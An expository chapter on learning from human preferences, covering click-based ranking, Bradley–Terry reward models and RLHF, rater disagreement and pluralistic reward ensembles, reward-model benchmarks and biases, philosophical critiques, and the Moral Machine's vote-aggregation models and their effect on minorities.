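The method is older than chatbots. Tesauro's 1989 network learned backgammon from experts' moves, with the position an expert chose counted as better than each available alternative. Expert moves are scarce, but search engines record millions of clicks, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims worked out how to turn clicks into comparisons. Suppose a user gets five results and clicks on the first, third and fifth. People mostly read results from the top, so she probably saw the second and fourth and passed them over. Joachims's rule ranks a clicked page above every unclicked page higher up the list, so the third result ranks above the second, and the fifth ranks above both the second and the fourth.

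The rule doesn't rank the first result above the second, although she clicked the first and skipped the second, because the first result gets many clicks just for being first. In an eye-tracking study published in 2005, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top two results, and users still clicked more often on whichever page came first. But if the rule ignores such clicks, every comparison favours a lower page over a higher one, so a learner could satisfy them all by reversing each list. Search engines can avoid this by swapping neighbouring results at random, so that each page gets the upper place half the time. They can also give more weight to clicks on positions that users look at less often. If only one user in five looks at the fifth result, each click there counts as five.

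RankNet trained a neural network on such pairs with the loss function that most reward models still use. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) calls RankNet pivotal for search engines and recommender systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then extended the idea from ranking items to training behaviour. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. By 2022 OpenAI was using the method to train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions.

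### Fitting the scores

Training a reward model takes four steps.

1. Sample two answers to the same prompt from a language model.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.
4. Adjust the model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the loss for one comparison is

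loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The σ term is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so the loss is small when that probability is high and large when it is low. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. The last column of the table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart, which equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person didn't choose.

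| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The constant can even differ between prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 5 for a poem and 3 for a recipe therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better. A high score also doesn't show that an answer is good, since the rater may have picked the less bad of two answers.

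Developers can use the scores without further training, by sampling several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling. In RLHF they instead train the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this problem:

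new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(β × score) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much weight the score has relative to the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90%, and A scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the chatbot would give A 45% of the time, and with β = 3, 98%. Adding a constant to both scores has no effect here either, because Z cancels it.

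### When raters disagree

A user asks whether she should tell her father that his illness is terminal. Answer A advises her to tell him, and answer B advises her to let him keep hoping. If 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The gap is the same if every rater is mildly unsure and picks A six times out of ten. If each rater answers only once, the data look the same in both cases, so no learning method can tell the cases apart.

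Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking each rater the same question twice and recording who gave which answer. Everyone in the divided population would repeat their first choice, while two independent answers from one person in the unsure population would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The difference matters when the disagreement is moral, though it may not matter much for a question of taste, such as which of two jokes is funnier. Unsure people could accept either answer, but in the divided population, 40% of people get advice they reject whenever the chatbot gives answer A. They may share a religion or come from countries where families usually shield the dying, but the gap between the answers' scores doesn't show this, or how strongly anyone feels. The scores would be the same even if the 60% only slightly preferred candour and the 40% thought answer A was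 cruel.

Training the chatbot can then make the minority view almost disappear. If the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time, β = 1 yields a 60–40 split, which matches the raters. With β = 10, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives answer A 98% of the time. Best-of-N sampling picks A whenever both answers are available. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that many data sets discard the disagreement even earlier, by replacing several raters' votes with the majority's choice. The recorded split is then 100–0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens.

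### What comparisons can recover

The usual theory of reward models assumes that every answer has a true score and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption. They start from the data, which give the probability that one answer beats the other for each prompt and pair of answers, and ask when a set of scores can reproduce these probabilities.

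Bradley–Terry scores can match people's preferences exactly if and only if each answer can be given a positive weight so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their weights. This holds if the winning and losing answers are drawn independently, for example from a good chatbot and a bad one. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between its share of the winners and its share of the losers. An answer that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers scores ln(3), or about 1.1. Conversely, any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from data of this kind. Independence fails badly when someone writes the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two are then closely related.

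With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, provided scores can represent those probabilities. If they can't, training produces the closest Bradley–Terry model, with closeness averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. More comparisons won't remove the remaining error.

A third answer to the daughter's question, answer C, shows how large that error can be. It advises her to ask her father how much he wants to know. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, the other 45% rank them C, B, A, and each pair appears equally often.

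| Pair | True share | Best-fitting Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A (tell him) over C (ask him) | 55% | 37% |
| A (tell him) over B (let him hope) | 55% | 73% |
| C (ask him) over B (let him hope) | 100% | 82% |

The model gives C the highest score and wrongly predicts that most people prefer it to A. The Borda count showed the same oddity earlier, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that RLHF with many raters amounts to that voting rule. C may well be the best advice, since nobody ranks it last, but developers would be wrong to read the scores as a record of majority opinion. In the earlier example with only two answers, the model recovered the correct share, 60%, but did not capture the fact that the population was divided.

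Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with known scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the Bradley–Terry model, and 6.6 when it didn't.

With limited data, a model's accuracy also depends on margin and connectivity. Margin is the size of the gaps between answers' true scores, which matters because a small error can reverse a narrow gap but not a wide one. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the answers that the model will have to rank. If raters compare A only with B and C only with D, the data don't show whether A is better than C. To test these effects, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on general instruction-following. The two data sets about safety gave accuracies of 74% and 75%.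 A third, SHP, gave 78% despite smaller margins, because it was better connected to the test questions. Data from the same source as the test gave 82%. The "correct" test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose replacing the single reward model with a small group of weighted reward models. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. For the divided population, where 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, two models would be enough, one with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores B higher.

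These models needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose raters split 50–50 on telling the father and also 50–50 on assisted dying. They could form two groups that disagree on both questions, or four equal groups, one for each combination of views. The shares are the same either way, so nobody can recover the groups without knowing who gave which answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any set of models that reproduces the shares.

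Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known shares. The proof uses the feedback arc set problem, which also made the Kendall distance hard to minimise. An approximate solution needs few models. One way to build it is to draw k raters at random and give each a reward model that copies their preferences. If the true share is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters it is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, regardless of population size. Halpern and colleagues also proved that one can remove models with extreme views from such a set with a limited loss of calibration.

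They train the models one after another. The first learns from the raters' vote shares, and each later one learns from the error that the group still makes. They recompute the weights after each addition. They tested this on four data sets in which several raters had judged each pair, though in one of them the "raters" were computer models. They compared the group with the best possible single model that always backs the majority, which has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 when raters split 60–40. On all four data sets, two to four models were enough to beat this benchmark on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at about six.

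Even an ordinary reward model can beat the benchmark. With a score gap of 0.41, it predicts a 60% share for A, which matches the vote on this pair exactly. But a chatbot trained hard on that score gives answer A nearly every time, much like a model that always picks the majority's choice. The group's main benefit is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model. They can then show the user several answers, let her choose the chatbot whose outlook suits her, or pick a chatbot at random according to the weights.

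Reproducing the raters' divisions isn't always desirable. If 10% of raters liked an answer that insults an ethnic group, random selection would show that answer to one user in ten. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or a refusal, is often safer. A model calibrated on pairs of answers can also still get the shares of first choices wrong when there are three or more answers, as Thies and colleagues illustrated for label ranking.

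### How accurate reward models are

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the highest score to the answer marked as correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most prompts had four answers, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, the open Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers and 97% on safety, but 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

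These questions mostly have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. All four answers were acceptable in general, but only one fitted each prompt.

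For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions from a data set that lists what each user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model then wrote one answer that met those wishes and one that avoided them.

| Test | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues: one of four, general quality | 25% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
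| Zhou and Li: one of two, style requested in the prompt | 50% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Zhou and Li: one of four, style requested in the prompt | 25% | – | 49.3% |
| Ma and colleagues: one of two, one user's wishes | 50% | 67–72%, by topic | 72–76%, by topic |

In the main test behind the last row, the reward models were given only the question and the answers, so they had to predict what users wanted without any information about them. Human checkers also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones, so some of the correct predictions may reflect ordinary quality. The poor results of Zhou and Li are harder to attribute to missing information, because the prompt contained everything the model needed.

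Language models can also act as judges without special training. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well they could tell whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just short of the roughly 90% that developers commonly want before using a judge for training.

An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those that scored higher on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots after training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer test did predict success in best-of-N sampling. In RLHF, however, performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families, so the top-scoring reward model can be a poor choice.

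### Which values the scores favour

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran moral tests on 27 models and studied five leading ones closely. One test described a situation and two possible actions, one of which broke a social norm. The five models were not told the norm, but they scored the action that followed it higher in 88% to 95% of cases. They seemed much weaker on a test of ethical theories, with near-chance results on utilitarian questions, but these results depended on the wording of the prompt. One model's accuracy rose from 42% to 69% when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, which is what the questions were about.

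They also offered the models a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence to continue a text. One model, Skywork-8B, chose the stereotype in 51% of pairs overall, close to neutral, because opposite biases cancelled out in the average. It chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender, 58% about occupation, 43% about race and 40% about religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. Models with higher scores on the first RewardBench did better on the moral tests, but not on gender bias. As with the hiring model that used names, a model can have high overall accuracy and still violate an ethical principle.

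Some of the values reflected in the scores don't come from the raters. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" All ten were built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and their scores differed between the two families.

Models built on Llama ranked words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Even when one developer trained a model of each kind on the same comparisons, the Llama model's top answers were variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma model's were variations of "Love".

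Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, it mostly disappeared, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are a narrow test, although earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer ones. The differences probably persist because few raters compare answers about love and freedom, which leaves the original language model's leanings in place.

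### Whether preferences are the right target

Better data and groups of reward models would capture people's preferences more faithfully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, *Philosophical Studies*, November 2024) questions the goal of capturing preferences. It rejects four common assumptions: that people act roughly as if they maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

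Developers who train reward models ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater can judge which explanation of tax law is clearer even if she has no interest in the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, because the rater is applying a standard rather than reporting what she wants. On this view, RLHF already trains chatbots to meet standards, and the comparisons are only evidence of what those standards require.

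A second argument is that a single score assumes people can trade their values off against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. But the daughter with the dying father may have no way to trade honesty off against kindness, and a reward model will rank the answers even if she has no ranking of them herself.

Preferences also change. People lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances, and a chatbot can influence what its users want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if satisfying preferences is the only measure, a system that respects people's choices looks the same as one that gets compliance by changing what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training fixes preferences as they were when developers collected them.

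Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, and let the people it affects negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good assistant recognises that it may not know the user's values, leaves hard choices to her, doesn't manipulate her and refuses to harm others. It would help the daughter think through her decision without claiming to know which choice is best.

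The best-known argument for combining preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility, that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the axioms. Even if the theorem applies, it doesn't justify RLHF as practised, because the weighted sum requires each person's utilities, including how strongly they feel, which pooled comparisons don't contain.

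A more modest reply is to aim for informed preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. This deals with mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. But it doesn't help when someone's values really change, for example after becoming a parent, because neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed.

One can also object that standards don't remove disagreement. People who disagree about telling the father may disagree just as much about what a good assistant should say, and someone still has to decide whose view counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the parties should bargain until they reach terms they can all accept, and should let different systems follow different standards. Bargaining is much slower than collecting clicks or ratings, and it may fail. But it could help in cases like the daughter's, since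 raters who disagree about whether to tell the father might still agree that answer C leaves the decision to him.

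## The Moral Machine: learning from choices about driving accidents

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. A team at the MIT Media Lab built it to find out how people want cars to handle these dilemmas. Other researchers then used the answers to train preference models that could, in principle, make the choice for the car. Because visitors are stating moral preferences, whether a machine should act on a model of them matters more here than it does for chatbot comparisons, where raters mostly judge quality.

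### The dilemmas and the answers

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Each shows what happens if the car stays on course and if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Every answer is therefore a pairwise comparison. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, while swerving kills the passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The dilemmas use 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as young against old, and others mix characters at random.

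In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They measured each of nine preferences as the probability that visitors spared characters with one trait minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite trait. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors choosing between young and old people spared the young about 75% of the time. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

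The answers varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Visitors to the site chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country.

### A system that combines 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues turned the answers into a decision procedure in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They had 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of about 14 from each of 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. Their system has four steps.

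1. Collect comparisons. Each outcome becomes a list of 23 numbers: how many of each of the 20 characters are involved, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. Fit a utility function to each voter. It gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's utility is the weighted sum of its features.
3. Average the weights of all the voters to get one summary model.
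4. When a new dilemma arises, compute the utility of each available outcome from the average weights and choose the highest.

The car would use the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do. The third step happens in advance, because a car has a split second to decide and can't consult 1.3 million models.

The second step uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry in which the noise in people's choices follows the normal distribution. If β is a voter's list of weights, and x and z are the features of two outcomes, then

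P(x over z) = Φ( β·(x − z) ).

Here β·(x − z) is the difference in utility, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The probability of a voter's actual choices has a single peak as the weights vary, so a computer can find the best-fitting weights quickly, even for a million voters.

The table shows a simplified example in which three voters care only about how many children and adults survive, and the car can save either one child or two adults.

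| Voter | Weight per child | Weight per adult | Utility of saving one child | Utility of saving two adults | Probability of choosing the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 82% |
| David | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Esther | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 46% |
| *Average weights* | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 54% |

David and Esther would usually save the adults, but the system saves the child because Chloe's weights are large enough to outweigh theirs in the average. As with Bradley–Terry scores, large weights reflect consistent choices rather than strong feelings. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently than to people who find the dilemmas hard.

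### Why common voting rules agree

With three or more outcomes, voting rules can pick different winners. In the earlier example of 100 voters and three means of transport, the train beat every rival head-to-head but the bicycle won the Borda count. A car's designers would seem to need a reason for choosing one rule over another, and some rules also take a long time to compute. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that neither problem arises with their summary model.

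The proof treats the model's probabilities as shares of an imaginary population of voters, so if a ranking has a probability of 30%, then 30% of the voters hold it. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. For example, in the Plackett–Luce model, for which the theorem also holds, weights of 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C give the following pairs of rankings.

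| A above B | Share | A and B exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30.0% | B, A, C | 21.4% |
| A, C, B | 20.0% | B, C, A | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 12.5% | C, B, A | 7.5% |

A swap-dominates B because the left-hand share is larger in every row. In both models, an outcome with higher utility always swap-dominates one with lower utility.

Most familiar voting rules, including the Borda count and plurality, treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike, and never harm an outcome when voters move it up their rankings. Suppose that a rule with these properties chose B and rejected A, although A swap-dominates B. We can then change the rankings of the surplus voters in each row of the table, such as the 8.6% by which "A, B, C" exceeds "B, A, C". We move B up to just below A, and then move A down to B's old place. Neither change can hurt B or help A, so B still wins and A still loses.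 But the new electorate is the old one with A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats outcomes alike must now choose A. This is a contradiction, so under any rule with these properties, the outcome with the highest utility always wins or ties.

A car that faces ten possible outcomes therefore only has to compute ten sums, and can ignore the 3.6 million ways to rank them. Under this model, a car using the Borda count also would not change its choice if a worse option were removed, although removing a losing candidate can change the Borda winner in an ordinary election.

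The theorem doesn't show that the 1.3 million voters would be satisfied with any of these rules. Their separate rankings can conflict in the same way as those in the transport example, but averaging the weights replaces the rankings with a single model that cannot represent such a conflict. Much of the moral choice about how to combine people's views therefore happens in the third step, before any voting rule applies.

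### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the steps separately. For the learning step they used artificial voters, whose true weights they knew.

| Comparison | Voters | How often the winner was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights against true weights, 10 features | Artificial | 84.3% with 30 answers per voter, 92.4% with 100 |
| Learned weights against true weights, 20 features | Artificial | 74.6% with 30 answers per voter, 88.2% with 100 |
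| Average weights against a vote by the individual models | Artificial | Up to 93.9% |
| Average weights against a vote by the individual models | Moral Machine | 98.2% with 2 outcomes, 95.1% with 10 |

The 98.2% shows only that averaging the weights loses little. It does not measure how accurately the system predicts moral choices, because both sides of the comparison rely on the same learned models, and an error in the model of a voter affects both.

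The models of individual voters may well be wrong. The tests on artificial voters above used 10 or 20 features and at least 30 answers per voter, but the real data had 23 features and about 14 answers per voter. When a model has more weights than answers to fit, many sets of weights can usually reproduce all of a voter's choices, even if the voter clicked at random. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few, but expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which donors, volunteers and staff compared possible recipients of donated food. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices.

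### Learning a person's values from eight answers

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tested their model by fitting it to each visitor's first eight answers and using it to predict the other five.

Their model differs from the voting system in two ways. First, it describes the characters by more abstract features. It converts a list of 24 numbers, covering the characters and factors such as a red light, into 18 features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A visitor's answer about a female doctor therefore also helps estimate how they value other women. The model calculates the probability of a choice by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the two outcomes' weighted sums.

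Second, the model is hierarchical. It assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the weights of their group, such as a country, and it estimates both levels at once. Suppose the people in a group give saving a child a weight of 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and one visitor's own answers suggest a weight of 3, with a variance of 4. The best estimate counts each figure in inverse proportion to its variance:

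(1/1 + 3/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4.

If she answered more questions and the variance of her own figure fell to 0.25, the estimate would rise to 2.6. The model also learns which weights are correlated. In a group where people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, an answer about one improves the estimate for the other.

Kim and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with three simpler versions. Two used one set of weights for everyone, one with the abstract features and one without, and the third fitted each person separately. They tested the models on groups of 4 to 128 people. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the group grew, but the separate models did not improve, because each learned from only one person's answers. The largest group supplied only 1,024 training answers, eight from each person. The hierarchical model's probabilities also matched response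 times, which it hadn't learned from. Among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer to answer dilemmas that the model rated close to 50–50.

The voting system thus needs at least several dozen answers per person for accurate individual models, while the hierarchical model can work with eight if it has enough similar people to learn from. However, the hierarchical model pulls its estimates of unusual people's preferences towards those of their group. For example, if a visitor rejects her country's preference for sparing the young but has answered only eight questions, the model will underestimate how much she differs from her compatriots.

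Both models use simple weighted sums, which might miss patterns in how people decide. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used more powerful machine learning on the same data to guide improvements to a simple model. They aimed to make the model more accurate while keeping it readable.

### From what people prefer to what is right

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that even a model that predicted every visitor's answers perfectly would only describe people. Such a model can legitimately be used to summarize a culture's preferences. A designer commits the naturalistic fallacy described earlier only when concluding from the data alone that a car ought to act on those preferences.

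Suppose a culture values the lives of an ethnic minority less than others. If the dilemmas had mentioned ethnicity, a model could have learned this bias and a car could have acted on it. The Moral Machine left ethnicity out, so the bias doesn't appear in its data. But leaving it out was an ethical choice that the designers could not have learned from the answers. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* concludes that the result is bad anthropology, because it hides a bias that people have, and bad ethics, because nobody has examined the remaining preferences. The site did include gender, fitness and social status, and the data alone can't show why those should count if race shouldn't. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features is contentious and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives.

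The system maximises utility only in the modeller's sense, which means that it reproduces people's choices, and a person who spares the executive rather than the homeless man may be acting on prejudice about social class. The system therefore can't be defended on the grounds that many philosophers consider maximising utility the right thing to do.

### Three tests for an action

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* proposes that principles set the conditions an action must meet, and that observation of people shows whether it meets them. The principles apply to action plans, which have the form "for reasons C, do A". A plan must pass three tests to be ethical, though passing all three may not be enough.

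The generalisation test requires that the agent can rationally believe it possible for everyone with the same reasons to act in the same way, while those reasons still hold and the agent still acts. In symbols, for an agent a:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that x takes reasons C to justify action A. A thief who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test, because if everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and he couldn't get away with it.

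The autonomy test forbids a plan if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans don't conflict if the agent can rationally believe that both actions can be carried out, or that the reasons for them can't both apply. Someone who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car the pedestrian hasn't seen passes the test, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming.

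The utility test requires that the agent can rationally believe the action produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

Suppose that a company trains the software of a driverless ambulance on the choices of human crews, who use the siren on every trip because it saves time. The model learns this preference and predicts the crews' choices perfectly. The crews' plan is to use the siren whenever it will get the ambulance there sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, emergency or not, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and then the siren would no longer save time. If so, the preference fails the generalisation test. Whether drivers would ignore sirens is a question of fact, which the company could investigate with a survey. The survey would inform the moral judgement, but the number of crews who like using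 the siren would not count in favour of the preference.

The tests are harder to apply to the Moral Machine's own dilemmas. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* considers a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will certainly die or suffer serious injury, so not braking fails the autonomy test. Braking passes because a crash with the car behind is not certain. The driver should therefore brake, and the utility test isn't needed. The same reasoning would require braking even if a crash were 95% likely and the car behind carried three people, which many would find hard to accept. In the Moral Machine, somebody is certain to die either way, so both actions seem to fail the autonomy test even though the car must take one of them.

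### The case for counting votes

This gap supports one of the main arguments for aggregation. Noothigattu and colleagues start from the fact that ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without agreeing, while a machine may have to act now. They don't claim to have found those principles themselves. They would like to add ethical and legal principles to the system over time, using the vote where the principles give no answer. A designer could, for example, use the three tests to rule out options and the voters' model to choose among the rest.

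Another argument for combining people's judgments is that individual mistakes can cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views may produce a morally better system than any one of those people. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of the voters share a prejudice, the majority is wrong whenever that prejudice determines their votes, and adding voters only makes this more certain.

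Gabriel (2020) gives a more philosophical reply in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that the central task is to identify fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, so designers don't need to find out what is really right. This avoids the naturalistic fallacy by adding the moral premise that a fair procedure gives its results some authority. It offers less support to the Moral Machine in particular, since visitors clicked on pictures of accidents and nobody asked them to endorse a principle.

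Awad and colleagues argue on practical grounds that people who reject the rules governing self-driving cars may refuse to buy them or to tolerate them on the roads. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age, a rule that conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues say that a government that adopts this rule should be ready to explain it and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, but they don't say that the commission should change it. Used this way, the data are evidence about how people will react, so the is–ought objection doesn't apply. Some researchers would go further and combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations, calls this approach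 "hybrid".

### What averaging does to minorities

If a vote's authority comes from its fairness, the method of counting needs to be fair. Averaging the voters' weights gives a minority less than its share of the decisions, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton found in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They considered two groups, each with members who agree among themselves, and represented each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is 90°, the groups disagree on 90/180, or half, of all cases. With a 30% minority, the average arrow lies about 23° from the majority's, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes. The same calculation for other angles gives the following results.

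| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

A minority loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority. The majority can also misreport its weights, exaggerating in the opposite direction from whatever the minority reports until the average matches the majority's true view. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

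Taking the median of voters' values for each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then always wins, even when everyone is honest. Picking one voter at random and following her model also removes that incentive, and it gives groups proportional influence, since a 30% minority decides 30% of the time. The objection is that life-and-death decisions would depend on a lottery.

Voting rules that take account of past decisions offer a less random way to share influence. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes several, including one based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894. Each decision creates a burden of 1, which is shared among the voters who approve of the chosen option. The rule chooses the option that keeps the largest individual burden as small as possible. Suppose seven voters always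 want A and three always want B. A wins the first two rounds, so each of its supporters has a burden of 2/7. A third win would raise that to 3/7, or 0.43, while a win for B would give each of its supporters a burden of only 1/3, so B wins. After ten rounds, A has won seven times and B three times.

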